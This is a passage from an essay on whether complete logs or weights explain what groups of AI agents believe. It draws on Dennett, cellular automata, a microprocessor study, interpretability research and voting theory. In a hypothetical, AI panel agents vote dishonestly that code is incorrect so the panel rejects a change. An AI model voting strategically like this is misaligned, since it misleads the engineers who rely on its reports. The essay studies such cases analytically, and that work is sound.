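Even so, the Martians would need a way to compare the results. If the broker dials with another finger, the air in his office moves differently, and from then on countless particles will be in different places. The two futures match only in such things as share prices and who owns what. A Martian who wants to know whether the change affected the market must therefore group physical states by price and ownership, or by some physical equivalent.

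An observer with unlimited computing power could find this grouping by trying every possible one, and could derive every other fact that follows from the particles and the laws. A critic can therefore fairly object that anyone who can compute all the alternatives already has the pattern, and that Dennett has not shown that there are facts about beliefs which a perfect physicist could never derive. But an observer who finds the grouping and uses it to say what the alternatives have in common has derived the higher-level description and still uses it.

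Dennett concedes a flaw in his story. The Martians might fail to apply concepts like belief and desire to us, but they couldn't lack them altogether. In one version, a Martian competes with an Earthling to predict what will happen after a woman's telephone rings. Her husband tells her that he is bringing his boss to dinner, and she asks him to buy wine. The Earthling predicts that a car will arrive within the hour carrying two people and a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only after calculating every turn and near-collision on the way, and the Earthling's success looks to him like magic. But a Martian who competes with someone already treats his opponent as having beliefs and wanting to win.

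It is also doubtful that the abilities of an unlimited observer should matter much. Even the small grid with one glider has 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible states, or about 10³⁰¹⁰, and no physical computer could go through them all. The philosophers James Ladyman and Don Ross build physical limits into their definition of a real pattern, which roughly requires that the pattern support predictions no physically possible device could make from a more economical one. McAllister (2026), in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, objects that this relies on present-day physics to settle what is real, when patterns were supposed to be our evidence for what the world contains. That is a problem for a general theory of reality, but less so for a question about what engineers can do with logs, where it seems reasonable to take physics for granted.

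Hilary Putnam argued in the 1970s that someone who deduces an outcome from all the physical details may still not have explained it. His example was a rigid cubical peg, 15/16 of an inch wide, and a board with two holes, one square and one round, each an inch across. The peg passes through the square hole but not the round one, and simple geometry explains why. The peg's sides are shorter than an inch, but the diagonal of its face is about 1.33 inches, so its corners catch on the round hole.

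In principle, one could deduce the same result from the position of every particle in the peg and the board. Putnam thought this deduction would not explain the result, because it hides the relevant facts (the sizes, shapes and rigidity) among many irrelevant ones. Wooden and steel pegs consist of different particles but fail to fit for the same reason. Like Dennett's broker, the peg could have been different in countless ways without changing the outcome.

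Ross (2020) notes in *Multiple Realizability, a Causal Perspective* that philosophers have appealed to the generality and broad scope of higher-level descriptions to argue that sciences such as psychology are autonomous from physics. Sober would reply, as he does to Fodor, that the detailed account also explains the outcome and that the choice between the two accounts is a matter of taste.

Preferring the geometry seems to be more than a matter of taste if someone wants to know what to change. The geometry shows at once that a smaller peg or a bigger hole would help and that a different wood would not. The particle account implies this too, but to see it, someone would have to repeat the deduction for other pegs and notice what the successful ones share. Putnam's geometry is therefore dispensable if an explanation only has to entail the outcome, but the particle account is incomplete without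 it if an explanation also has to identify what made the difference.

### Codes, kettles and dead salmon

Dennett's test depends on the length of descriptions, which varies with the language used to write them. Someone could invent a code in which the single letter F stands for one picture of random dots, which would make that picture look highly compressible. Dennett replies that a code has to cover every possible picture. There are 2⁹⁰⁰ pictures of 900 dots, so on average their descriptions can't be much shorter than 900 bits.

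The mathematical theory of compression gives a more general answer. It measures a string by the length of the shortest program that produces it, and switching to another general-purpose programming language changes this length by at most a fixed amount, which can matter for short strings but hardly matters for long ones. The 18-bit description of the glider works only if the receiver already knows what a glider is. Explaining this might take a few hundred bits, which is far less than 10,000 but more than the 70 bits needed to list the five cells. Including the explanation makes the total description shorter than listing cells when there are many gliders to describe.

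No general method can find the shortest program for every string. Anyone can show that data contain a pattern by producing a shorter description, but failing to find one doesn't prove there is none. An engineer who sees no order in a log may not have thought of the right description.

People can also see patterns that aren't there. According to the Santa Fe Institute, the philosopher Tyler Millhouse warns that humans are "on a hair-trigger" for seeing patterns, and gives the example of a brain scan that seemed to show activity in a dead salmon. He proposes a stricter criterion than Dennett's, under which both the pattern and the rule for matching it to the physical system must be simple. A rule is simple in this sense if a short program can compute it.

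Gliders easily pass this test, because a program can recognise them from a list of 16 arrangements of five cells. Someone could also match the successive states of a boiling kettle to the moves of a famous chess game, but the matching rule would have to contain the whole game. For a group of agents, Millhouse's criterion would favour a rule that applies in the same way to every transcript. If an analyst can find the group's belief only by adding an exception for each message that doesn't fit, she has probably invented the pattern.

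A more radical objection is that usefulness has nothing to do with reality. Champagne (2013), in *Choosing between the long and short informational routes to psychological explanation*, develops this objection on behalf of Paul Churchland, who expects neuroscience to replace talk of beliefs altogether. On this view, noise exists only in our descriptions, not in matter. A cell-by-cell account may be tedious, but it is never wrong, whereas a shorter account that allows for errors is no longer fully about the world. Champagne replies that almost all of science would fail this standard. Astronomers, for example, use Newton's laws to compress their records of where the planets have been.

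This reply shows that compression is legitimate, but not that every useful short description corresponds to something real. Dennett goes further, and his test is whether people can profit by betting on a pattern. He remarks that astrologers also offer an elaborate system of patterns, but nobody has got rich by betting on them, only by selling them.

McAllister denies that either compression or prediction can separate real patterns from bogus ones. Mathematically, any string of data is the sum of any pattern one likes and a remainder. Suppose a structure in the world causes one pattern in some data, and a second, bogus pattern has no cause. McAllister says we could rearrange the other causes at work so that the bogus pattern compressed the new data better than the real one. But if we arranged those causes to make the data follow the second pattern, that pattern would then have a cause. McAllister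 himself concludes that every pattern is evidence of some structure in the world. Even if he is right, some patterns would still predict far better than others, which is what matters to someone deciding whether to keep a description.

Dennett accepts that, on his view, two people might credit the same person with different beliefs, predict her behaviour about equally well overall and still disagree about some important decision, with no deeper fact to settle which of them is right about her beliefs. If this can also happen with groups of agents, two engineers could disagree about what a group believed even after studying its complete log.

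### Predicting a blurred automaton

The physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld have used computers to search for higher-level descriptions of systems far simpler than a stock market. They studied elementary cellular automata, in which the cells form a single row and are black or white. A cell's next colour depends only on its present colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can be coloured in eight ways, and a rule assigns a next colour to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules, which Stephen Wolfram numbered from 0 to 255.

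Wolfram suggested that many of the more complex automata are computationally irreducible, which means that there is no shortcut to finding their state after a million steps. One has to run them for a million steps or do an equivalent amount of work. Israeli and Goldenfeld (2004), in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, point out that this is a problem only for someone who wants to predict every cell. They looked for coarser descriptions in the following way:

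1. Divide the row into blocks of N cells.
2. Choose a projection P, which assigns a coarse state to each possible block. Different blocks can have the same coarse state, so this step throws information away.
3. Check every possible arrangement of three neighbouring blocks. The coarse state of the middle block after N steps must depend only on the coarse states of the three blocks at the start.
4. If any arrangement fails the check, try another P or another N.

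When a projection P passes, the coarse states follow an exact rule, g. Running the original rule f for N steps on a row of cells a and then projecting the result gives the same answer as projecting first and applying g once: P(fᴺ(a)) = g(P(a)). The projection serves as a bridge law, and the coarse rule follows from the original one.

Rule 146 is a good example, because it produces patterns that look random. Under this rule, a cell becomes black only if it and both its neighbours are black, or if it is white and exactly one neighbour is black. We can group the cells into blocks of three and call a block black only if all three of its cells are black. Three black cells in a row can arise only from five black cells in a row one step earlier. Those must have come from seven, and those from nine. So a block is black after three steps only if it and both neighbouring blocks were black at the start.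 The blocks therefore follow rule 128, which is easy to predict because every stretch of black blocks shrinks from both ends until it disappears.

Changing a few cells in the initial state of rule 146 can have effects that spread without limit. But if the change leaves the initial coarse states unchanged, it never affects the coarse history. This is an exact version of Dennett's claim that the broker could have moved his fingers differently without affecting the market.

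*Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2006), a longer paper by the same two physicists, gives an example with a more familiar collective description. Rule 184 is a simple model of traffic in which each black cell is a car that moves one cell to the right whenever the cell ahead is empty. When the cells are grouped in pairs, the coarse states are no cars, one car and two cars, which correspond roughly to an open road, flowing traffic and a jam. The coarse rule describes how jams develop without tracking individual cars. Jams move left even though cars only move right, because cars leave at the front of a jam and others join at the back.

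Both papers report that this method worked for 240 of the 256 rules. The exceptions were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, along with their mirror images and colour reversals. Israeli and Goldenfeld suspected that they had failed on these only because they lacked computing power, but *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata* (2020) cites a later paper titled "Irreducible elementary cellular automata found".

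Some of the 240 successes are trivial, so the figure makes the result sound stronger than it is. Rule 110 can carry out any computation that a computer can, and it is the only elementary rule that Israeli and Goldenfeld knew to be proven irreducible. Their simplest coarse description of it relies on the fact that the rule never produces the sequence 01010. If we label that block 1 and every other block of five cells 0, we can predict that all the labels will be 0 from the next coarse step on. The prediction is correct, but we learn almost nothing from it about what rule 110 does. Other descriptions keep nearly all the detail, for example by merging just two of the 64 possible blocks of six cells.

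The system therefore determines which projections work, but people still have to choose among them according to what they want to know, as Israeli and Goldenfeld conclude. A computer can test every projection only when the blocks are small. Israeli and Goldenfeld tried all 65,534 ways to sort the possible blocks of four cells into two coarse states, excluding the two that put every block in the same state. For blocks of five cells there are more than four billion ways, and for blocks of six about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. A block of six cells has only 64 possible forms, and a short message between two AI agents has far more. Nobody could therefore find the useful group descriptions in a log by trying every possible grouping, so someone has to guess which groupings are worth testing.

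## A microprocessor with every signal recorded, and a language model with open weights

Israeli and Goldenfeld had to search for useful groupings of cells because nobody knew them in advance. Engineers know the useful groupings in a computer chip because they designed them. A chip is therefore a good test of how much people can learn from a complete record when they start without the right concepts, because researchers can check their conclusions against the design.

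Many neuroscientists hope to understand the brain once they have recorded enough of it. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested this hope on the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I home computer. They treated the chip as a brain and the video games it ran as its behaviour, and applied the standard methods of neuroscience to it.

The chip has 3,510 transistors, which are switches that an electrical signal turns on or off. The Visual6502 project had photographed the chip under a microscope and traced its wiring, which made it possible to simulate the voltage on every wire and the state of every transistor. The simulation produces about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second. Jonas and Kording ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall for ten seconds each, with nobody at the controls. They could also change any transistor and rerun a game.

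### Donkey Kong transistors

Neuroscientists often study what an animal can no longer do after losing part of its brain. Jonas and Kording did the equivalent by forcing one transistor at a time to stay on and checking whether the chip still got far enough to draw the first frame of each game. All three games failed for 1,560 transistors, two games for 200 and a single game for 186. The other 1,565 made no difference. (These counts add up to 3,511, so one of them must be off by one.)

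No part of the chip is specific to any game, though someone who knew nothing about computers might conclude that it contains Donkey Kong transistors. The transistors belong to circuits that do simple jobs such as adding, and one game presumably needed a job during those first moments that the other two did not.

This should worry the colleague, who hopes to delete messages and rerun the agents to learn why the group gave up on the test. Donkey Kong would not have started with a certain transistor stuck, but we can't tell from this what the transistor does or whether a fourth game would need it. The transistor experiment was also crude, because a transistor that is stuck on is not the same as a missing one, and a chip that draws one frame may still fail later.

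The other methods also turned up real structure that was hard to interpret:

- **Wiring.** An algorithm sorted some of the transistors into types by their connections. The types partly matched different roles, such as storing a value, although the chip has only one physical type of transistor.
- **Tuning curves.** Jonas and Kording plotted how often each transistor switched on against the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few responded strongly to brightness, but the five examples in the paper have no direct connection with it.
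- **Correlations.** Among 64 transistors, most pairs showed little or no correlation, as if each worked independently. But a model that assumed independence failed badly at predicting how many would switch on together.
- **Influence between regions.** They tested whether past activity in one region of the chip helped to predict activity in another. This correctly showed that the registers, which store small amounts of data, affect the accumulator, which holds results. For Pitfall, it missed the influence in the other direction.
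- **Dimensionality reduction.** They compressed the activity of all the transistors into six signals and compared these with 25 signals whose purpose they already knew. One of the six closely followed the chip's clock, and another followed whether the chip was reading or writing memory.

The last result is the most impressive, but Jonas and Kording could interpret the six signals only because they already had names for the other 25. They also chose the number six by hand because it gave the most readable results.

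### What an engineering student knows

Electrical engineering students understand the chip differently. They know that it fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out and moves on to the next. An instruction might add the numbers in two registers. The arithmetic logic unit, which does the addition, contains an adder for eight-bit numbers. This adder consists of one-bit adders, which consist of logic gates, which consist of transistors.

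A one-bit adder takes two bits and a carry from the previous column, and produces a sum bit and a new carry. If both bits are 1 and there is no carry, it produces 0 and carries 1, because one plus one is 10 in binary. Three inputs allow only eight combinations, so anyone with the wiring diagram can check whether a given set of transistors is a one-bit adder by trying all eight. The definition of an adder works like one of Nagel's bridge laws. Given that definition, the statement that the chip contains adders follows from the record.

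But the record doesn't include this definition. Jonas and Kording say they could have looked for adders if they had known the chip had any.

Jonas and Kording's results count against the methods they used, but don't show that the record is insufficient. They think neuroscientists could understand a microprocessor with a different approach. They watched only three games starting up, and they say that removing transistors would have taught them much more if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation, such as one addition. A critic of complete logs can fairly say that more data did not make up for missing concepts, but the results leave open whether better experiments would have produced those concepts.

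### Deriving and understanding

Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process epistemically opaque to a person if she does not know every element of it that matters for what she wants to know. It is essentially opaque to her if, given the kind of being she is, she could never know them all. A simulation with billions of steps is opaque even to the scientist who wrote the program. The philosopher Hajo Greif quotes Humphreys's earlier description of transparency as the ability to break down what happens between input and output into modular steps, which the engineering student can do with the chip.

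De Regt and Dieks (2003), in *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding*, describe what the student has gained. On their account, scientists find a theory intelligible if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without exact calculation. For example, someone who understands the kinetic theory can see that heating a gas in a sealed container will raise its pressure, because faster molecules hit the walls harder and more often. Whether a theory is intelligible depends on scientists' skills and background, so it can change over time.

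Suppose that the wire that carries from the fourth bit of the chip's adder to the fifth is stuck at 0. A student can see at once that the chip will still add 3 and 4 correctly, because the sum fits into four bits, but will give 1 as the sum of 9 and 8, because the 16 in 17 gets lost. Someone who knows only about transistors can get both answers by simulating the whole chip, but will have to simulate it again for the next pair of numbers. Most students wouldn't know how to derive either answer from the voltages. A person can therefore understand a result or be able to derive it from the details without being able to do both.

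An individualist can again reply that this concerns human limits, not the chip. Humphreys does define opacity relative to whoever is studying the process, and the chip doesn't change when a student learns what an adder is. Engineers could stop talking about adders without losing any facts, but they would lose a lot of practical understanding.

Human limits explain why we need a shorter description, but not why this one works so well. Most ways of dividing 3,510 transistors into groups would be useless. The label "adder" is useful because the transistors it refers to produce the sum of their inputs. An engineer could replace them with a different, equally fast design, and every program would run as before. Jonas and Kording mention a similar standard, by which we understand part of a system when we can describe its inputs, its outputs and the relation between them well enough to build a substitute.

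Alvarado (2021) argues in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity* that some opacity in computer simulations and machine learning does not arise from the limitations of the people studying them. The 6502 is a poor example, since undergraduates learn how such chips work. Language models may be a better one, because training produced their internal structure and nobody knows whether an accurate account of it could be short enough for a person to grasp.

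### Opening up a language model

Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can recompute and alter a language model's activations. An open-weight model is therefore as accessible as the simulated chip, but researchers have no equivalent of the engineering course for it.

The obvious place to start is the model's artificial neurons, each of which outputs a single number. But a neuron often responds to many unrelated things, and one likely reason is that models represent more concepts than they have neurons. Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns of activity that each correspond to something recognisable, such as the city of Copenhagen. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed a method for following the influence of features on one another:

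1. Train a second network, called a transcoder, to imitate the model's neurons using millions of features, of which only a few are active at any time.
2. Put the transcoder into the model in place of the neurons.
3. For one particular prompt, add corrections for everything the transcoder gets wrong, so that the output is exactly the same as the original model's.
4. Draw a graph of how the active features affected each other and the next token, and remove the parts that mattered least.
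5. Group related features by hand, then strengthen or suppress them in the original model to check that the effects agree with the graph.

Without the corrections in step 3, the best transcoder for a small 18-layer model led to the same next token as the original on about 50% of test prompts, which excluded those where the original model was wrong or gave its prediction a very high probability. The transcoder reproduced the neurons' output with an error of about 11.5%, compared with 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. In one representative graph for the small model, features supplied 80% of the input to the nodes that mattered, but only 61% of the influence running from the prompt to the output passed entirely through features. The rest passed through the corrections, which Ameisen and colleagues cannot interpret and call "dark matter". Removing the least important parts of a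 graph typically leaves a tenth of the nodes but reduces the behaviour explained by 20%.

In a companion paper on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the team reported that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Sometimes the graphs explained almost nothing. When the model refused a malware request disguised with scrambled spelling, the team could not trace what had led to the refusal, because nearly every node for the scrambled words was a correction. The graphs also left out attention, the process that determines which earlier words the model draws on. The team has since extended the method to attention, though many questions about it remain open.

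Even good features may be too specific to be useful. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during", and found that no single feature was active on all of them. To describe what the twelve cases had in common, they had to group several features under a label they chose. They do this often, and they admit that it is laborious and probably loses information. *ADAG* (2026) automates this with a program that groups features and describes each group in ordinary language. So researchers still add a layer of higher-level description to make sense of the features.

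### How much more researchers can see in 2026

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, published a different approach in July 2026. For each word in the model's vocabulary, researchers find the pattern of activations that, averaged over a thousand prompts, makes the model more likely to produce that word now or later. They can then list the words whose patterns are active at any point, including words the model never writes. According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, about 25 such patterns are typically active at once in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and they account for at most 10% of the variance in the activations. This percentage doesn't measure their share of the computation.

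The model relies heavily on this small part for reasoning in several steps. Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answers 8, and the pattern for "spider" becomes active along the way. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that when researchers replaced this pattern with the one for "ant", the model answered 6. When they removed the most active patterns throughout, the model's accuracy on problems with several steps fell to almost zero, but it still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before.

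In another experiment, they gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then identified the language as French, and when they asked for an author who wrote in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it continued in good Spanish.

The model's answers to questions suggest that it believed the passage was in French, but its continuation suggests that it didn't. The researchers had access to every activation, but whether the model believed this still depends on what counts as a belief. The colleague's claim that "agent 7 believed" something could have the same problem. If he accepts it anyway because it usually predicts what agent 7 will do, he needs another reason to reject a group description that predicts equally well.

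In May, Linsefors and Sharkey (2026) wrote that researchers had found a lot of structure in activations but had made little progress on how the weights compute with them, and proposed a method for working this out. In November, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) reported in their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that current methods still explain only a fraction of what models do, and that the most detailed ones can cost too much to run on the largest models. They consider any translation of a network into a causal model that people can read to be "inherently lossy". The loss is also hard to measure, because that would require understanding the original computation.

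Barez and colleagues also describe a case in which the networks were small and researchers could inspect everything. The networks had learned to combine the elements of a mathematical group, which is a set with a rule for combining any two members (not a group of agents). In 2023 one team worked out an explanation of how the networks did this. A second team argued in 2024 that this explanation was incomplete and offered another. In 2025 a third team found both incomplete and proposed a broader account that covered the two. The teams disagreed even though no data were missing, because several explanations can fit the same weights and experiments, at least until somebody thinks of a test that separates them.

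### Many models in conversation

A group of agents is in some ways easier to study than a chip. Agents affect one another through messages, shared files and tool results, most of which people can read, whereas the voltage on a wire means nothing to an observer who doesn't know what the wire is for. The engineer also knows from the start where one agent ends and the next begins. Agents that write out their reasoning may also leave less to find inside the model. When researchers removed the active word patterns from Claude Sonnet 4.5, it did much better on mathematics problems if it could write down its steps. They took this to mean that the model was writing down what it would otherwise have to hold in its activations, although written reasoning doesn't always reflect the computation faithfully.

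The tools for looking inside a model, however, work on one model at a time. Suppose agent 12 gives up on the test after reading a message from agent 7. An attribution graph might connect certain words in the message to the next word that agent 12 wrote. Explaining why agent 7 sent the message would take another graph for each of its words, and agent 7 may have been replying to agent 4. Gaps in the account of each agent could compound quickly. As a very rough calculation, if features carried 61% of the influence at each of five such steps, and the losses multiplied, they would carry about 8% of it along the whole chain.

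The work would also take far too long by hand. In 2025, Anthropic said that its researchers needed a few hours to understand the graphs for prompts of only tens of words. At three hours for every 50 words, a transcript of 100,000 words would take 6,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work, and the engineer has twenty agents. Automation will probably reduce this time a great deal, but someone would still have to combine thousands of graphs.

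To piece the logs together, the engineer would need to look for a particular pattern, such as a division of labour, a convention or a shared plan. These patterns are to the agents roughly what adders are to transistors. She has to think of a pattern before she can test for it.

Jonas and Kording could tell that their methods had fallen short because they knew what a good explanation of the chip looks like. The analyst has no such explanation to compare hers with, because nobody designed the beliefs that twenty agents form while working on a program. Jonas and Kording suggest that neuroscientists test their methods on chips before trusting them on brains. Researchers could do the same for groups of agents by building some with a known structure, such as a fixed chain of command or a false belief planted in one member, and giving an analyst only the logs. If her method can't recover that structure,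 there is little reason to trust it on a group that organised itself.

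## A panel of three agents whose every vote is logged

Groups whose structure engineers have chosen should be the easiest to explain, and one of the simplest is a panel that votes. Suppose three AI agents, A, B and C, review changes to a program. The panel should approve a change only if it is correct (P) and within the scope of the task (Q). Each agent votes on the two questions separately. One agent then runs a short script that counts the votes, so the log contains the script as well as every vote.

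The agents disagree about one change. A thinks it is correct and in scope, B thinks it is correct but out of scope, and C thinks it is in scope but incorrect. Only A would approve it, yet two of the three think it is correct, and two think it is in scope. Under a premise-based procedure, the script takes a majority vote on P and on Q and approves the change if both pass, as they do here. Under a conclusion-based procedure, the script counts the agents' overall verdicts and rejects the change by two votes to one.

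Philosophers call this problem the discursive dilemma. If the panel settled all three questions by majority, it would hold that the change is correct and in scope but should not go in, even though each agent's own views are consistent. Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that no voting rule, majority or otherwise, can guarantee complete and consistent answers to connected questions like these if it treats all members alike and settles every question in the same way from the votes on that question alone.

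### Same verdicts, opposite decisions

Now suppose the agents vote on a second change, again under the premise-based procedure.

| | First change: correct? | In scope? | Verdict | Second change: correct? | In scope? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | approve | yes | yes | approve |
| B | yes | no | reject | no | no | reject |
| C | no | yes | reject | yes | no | reject |
| Panel | yes | yes | approve | yes | no | reject |

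Each agent gives the second change the same verdict as the first, but the panel approves the first and rejects the second. The members' verdicts on whether to approve a change therefore don't determine the panel's verdict. The full profile (every member's vote on P and on Q) and the procedure together determine it, and the log contains both.

The engineer's colleague can derive the panel's decision from the log, even though he can't say that "the panel approved the change" just means that most of its members did. This is far easier than deriving what twenty agents believed about a test, because the engineers chose the bridge law, the rule linking the members' votes to the panel's decision, when they wrote the script.

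Each agent can vote in four ways, so there are 4³ = 64 possible profiles. Half of the eight ways to vote on P produce a majority for it, and likewise for Q, so 16 of the 64 profiles lead to approval. In six of those 16, only one agent would have approved the change. With 11 agents, 1,048,576 of 4,194,304 profiles lead to approval, and a single supporter can still be enough, because two majorities of six need to share only one member. If the panel also had to check that each change has adequate tests (R), it could approve a change that all three agents would reject, each on a different ground.

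One line of code covers all these profiles, so multiple realization doesn't prevent the derivation. The colleague can replace "the panel approved" with "at least two agents voted yes on each question". He then no longer refers to the panel's opinion, but he still uses a group-level variable, because the number of yes votes is a fact about the panel and not about A, B or C.

### What List and Pettit claim

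List and Pettit went on to argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that some groups are agents in their own right. In their view, such a group consists only of its members and the way they are organised. But a group that has to stay consistent must sometimes accept what most of its members reject, so nobody can work out its attitude on each question from its members' attitudes on that question alone. List and Pettit conclude that talk of group agents is not redundant, because people who looked only at individuals would miss something needed to explain and predict what the group does.

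They are especially interested in groups that correct themselves. In what they call a straw-vote procedure, the members vote, look for inconsistencies, and then decide together which answer to revise. The three agents could choose between giving up P, giving up Q and approving the change. A second vote may not settle the matter, however:

- A prefers approving to giving up Q, and giving up Q to giving up P.
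- B would rather give up Q than P, but prefers either to approving, because it cares most about stopping the change.
- C would rather give up P than approve, but prefers approving to giving up Q, because it cares most about getting the premises right.

Majorities then prefer approving to giving up Q, giving up Q to giving up P, and giving up P to approving.

A complete log would not refute List and Pettit, since they already accept that facts about the members and their organisation determine what the group thinks. They deny that the group's view on a question reduces to the members' views on that question, and the table supports them. They also claim that we need the group's view to explain what the group does, but that is a claim about explanation, not facts.

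List and Spiekermann (2013), in *Methodological Individualism and Holism in Political Science*, offer a test for when such a claim is true. On their account, we need a group-level explanation when a social regularity would survive changes in the individual-level facts that realize it. They agree with individualists that political events result from what individuals think and do, but also with holists, who give groups or institutions a role of their own in explanations, that a description of individuals can leave out properties that matter. They apply the test to ethnic conflict, social networks and international relations.

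Suppose a program merges every change the panel approves, whichever of the 16 approving vote profiles occurs. "The panel approved it" is then a good explanation of why the first change was merged, and the exact votes add nothing that mattered to the merge. But four of the six votes were yes, and changing any one of those four would have led the panel to reject the change. An explanation of the approval should therefore cite individual votes. If all six votes had been yes, no single vote would have made a difference. So even for one event, the right level of explanation depends on which step needs explaining.

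### Can a group speak for itself?

Flanagan (2017), in *What do aggregation results really reveal about group agency?*, accepts the dilemma but thinks List and Pettit draw the wrong conclusion from it. In simplified form, he reconstructs their argument as follows:

1. The rules people rely on when they ascribe intentions to groups can't guarantee rational intentions. So the group intentions that people identify are not all both rational and determined by a rule.
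2. All of them are rational.
3. Therefore, rules that start from the members' attitudes do not determine all of them.

Flanagan uses "rational" to mean that an intention fits the group's beliefs about the reasons for acting and that the group can reflect on any conflict between the two. He doesn't count a premise-based procedure as rational in this sense, because it removes the conflict mechanically.

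Flanagan says List and Pettit assume, without saying so, that we can identify a group's intention even if no rule determines it. Step 3 follows from the first two steps without this assumption. But if the assumption is false, a rule determines every group intention we can identify. Step 1 then implies that some of these intentions are not rational, so List and Pettit have to give up step 2 and can't use it to reach step 3.

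Flanagan argues that it is false because groups can't speak for themselves. We can learn what a prime minister intends from her own words, or from a spokesman who has talked to her, without knowing anything about her brain. She knows her own thoughts in a way that nobody else does. A group's spokesperson has no such source. According to Flanagan, he can only find out how the members voted and apply the rule that turns their votes into a decision.

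Court decisions support Flanagan's view that group intentions need not be fully rational. In *National Mutual Insurance Co. v. Tidewater Transfer Co.* (1949), the US Supreme Court reached a result that most of the justices' stated reasons did not support. Justice Felix Frankfurter complained in dissent that "conflicting minorities in combination bring to pass a result". Lawyers still treat such results as decisions of the court. Flanagan therefore proposes a weaker standard for groups. A group's preferences must not be circular, as they were in the straw vote above, but its decision need not fit its beliefs about the reasons for that decision.

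His conclusion suits the logged panel, where anyone can see the rule that determines the verdict. But his claim that we can identify a group's attitudes only in this way is doubtful. Someone who saw which of several hundred changes the panel had merged could work out, without knowing how it counts votes, that it wants correct changes that are in scope. Flanagan thinks behaviour other than speech can reveal anger but not something as specific as a decision to ban a drug. A long record of merges seems specific enough, although he could object that it is only evidence of what the members and the script did.

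Flanagan's contrast between people and groups is also less clear for language models, because nobody has established that they have special access to their own states. When researchers altered the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5, it called a Spanish passage French but went on writing in Spanish. If an agent's testimony can't settle what it believes, we may have to identify its beliefs from its behaviour or its internal workings, as we do for a group. Flanagan says his argument undermines List and Pettit's position but doesn't strictly refute it.

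### Agents that vote to get their way

Moen objects in *Redundant Group Agency* that even if a group has attitudes, ascribing them may not help anyone predict what it will do. He starts from Dennett's standard, which List and Pettit also accept, that something is an agent if we can predict and explain its behaviour better by treating it as one. List and Pettit add that a group agent must, as far as possible, have true beliefs about its surroundings. Moen argues that members who care about the outcome often have a reason to vote dishonestly, and that the group then ends up with false beliefs.

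B could have stopped the first change by voting that the code was incorrect. The panel would then have recorded the code as incorrect, although A and B both believed it was correct.

In Moen's own example, all three members of a political party believe that greenhouse gases cause global warming. Two of them oppose policies to cut emissions, so they vote that greenhouse gases do not cause warming. The example is weaker than it looks, because the same two members also reject the claim that warming would justify such policies. The party would have rejected the policies even if everyone had voted honestly, so the false votes give the two members only some protection in case others change their minds.

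A stronger case is easy to construct. Suppose the panel votes on R as well, and all three agents know that the code is correct. B thinks the change is out of scope, and C thinks it lacks tests. If they all voted honestly, each question would pass and the panel would approve the change. So B and C both vote that the code is incorrect, and otherwise vote honestly. The panel then rejects the change because of an error that none of its members believes exists. If either B or C alone went back to voting honestly, the change would be approved.

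An engineer who treated this panel as one agent would look for the evidence that had persuaded it and find none. To explain the vote, she would have to consider the goals of B and C. Moen concludes that we should treat such a group as several agents.

List and Pettit foresaw strategic voting and showed that members have no reason to vote dishonestly if the procedure meets two conditions. The group's answer to each question must depend only on the votes on that question, and extra support for an answer must never turn the group against it. Premise-based voting fails the first condition, because the votes on P and Q determine whether the group approves the change.

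Conclusion-based voting works better when members care only about the outcome. But a panel that rejected the first change by voting only on the conclusion could not tell the programmer whether to correct the change or leave it out. List and Pettit also suggest getting members to care more about the premises than the outcome, perhaps in a society that esteems people for thinking about the common good. They admit that this is hard to achieve. Moen thinks this makes group agency an ideal that real groups will often fall short of.

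Engineers have more options with AI agents than reformers have with party members. They can ask one agent only whether the code is correct and another only whether it is in scope, without telling either what the answer is for. But the panel could then approve a change that both agents would reject. This would happen if the first agent believed the code was correct but out of scope, the second believed it was in scope but incorrect, and each decided only its own question.

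Moen mentions a similar case as a failure of group agency, but thinks it is rare among people. It may be more common among AI agents, since engineers often give them separate specialities. The result isn't obviously a failure. If each agent is right about its own speciality, the panel is right to approve the change, and both agents would have been wrong to reject it.

Engineers can also check for strategic voting by restarting B from a saved point and asking it only whether the code is correct. If B now answers yes, its earlier vote was probably strategic, although its doubts about scope might have affected its honest judgement of the code.

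When the agents do vote honestly, the panel's beliefs can be more accurate than any one agent's. Suppose each agent is right about each question 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. A majority is then right about any given question 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6% of the time, and about both P and Q about 80% of the time, while a single agent gets both right only 64% of the time. A premise-based panel would therefore approve about 80% of the changes that deserve approval, and a conclusion-based panel only about 70%. But three agents with the same weights may well make the same mistakes, and if they always did, the panel would be no more accurate than one of them.

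Moen anticipates the reply that individuals can be just as unreliable as groups. His example is Linda, who denies that emissions cause warming because she doesn't want to consume less. He thinks she is still an agent, since there are no smaller agents inside her voting strategically. But by Dennett's standard, only how well we can predict Linda or the party should matter, not what goes on inside them. If a person can sometimes think wishfully and still be an agent, then a group can still be one when its members sometimes vote strategically. Moen can still say that groups go wrong more often, but someone has to measure how often, and the answer may vary with the voting rule.

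### When two models give the same answer

In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond propose a way of measuring this. They count a group as a collective agent if its joint actions can be predicted by treating them as rational and goal-directed. They start with a causal game, a model of how agents' decisions, chance events and payoffs affect one another. Their version also includes the policies agents use to make decisions, so it covers how each agent would change its policy if its circumstances changed.

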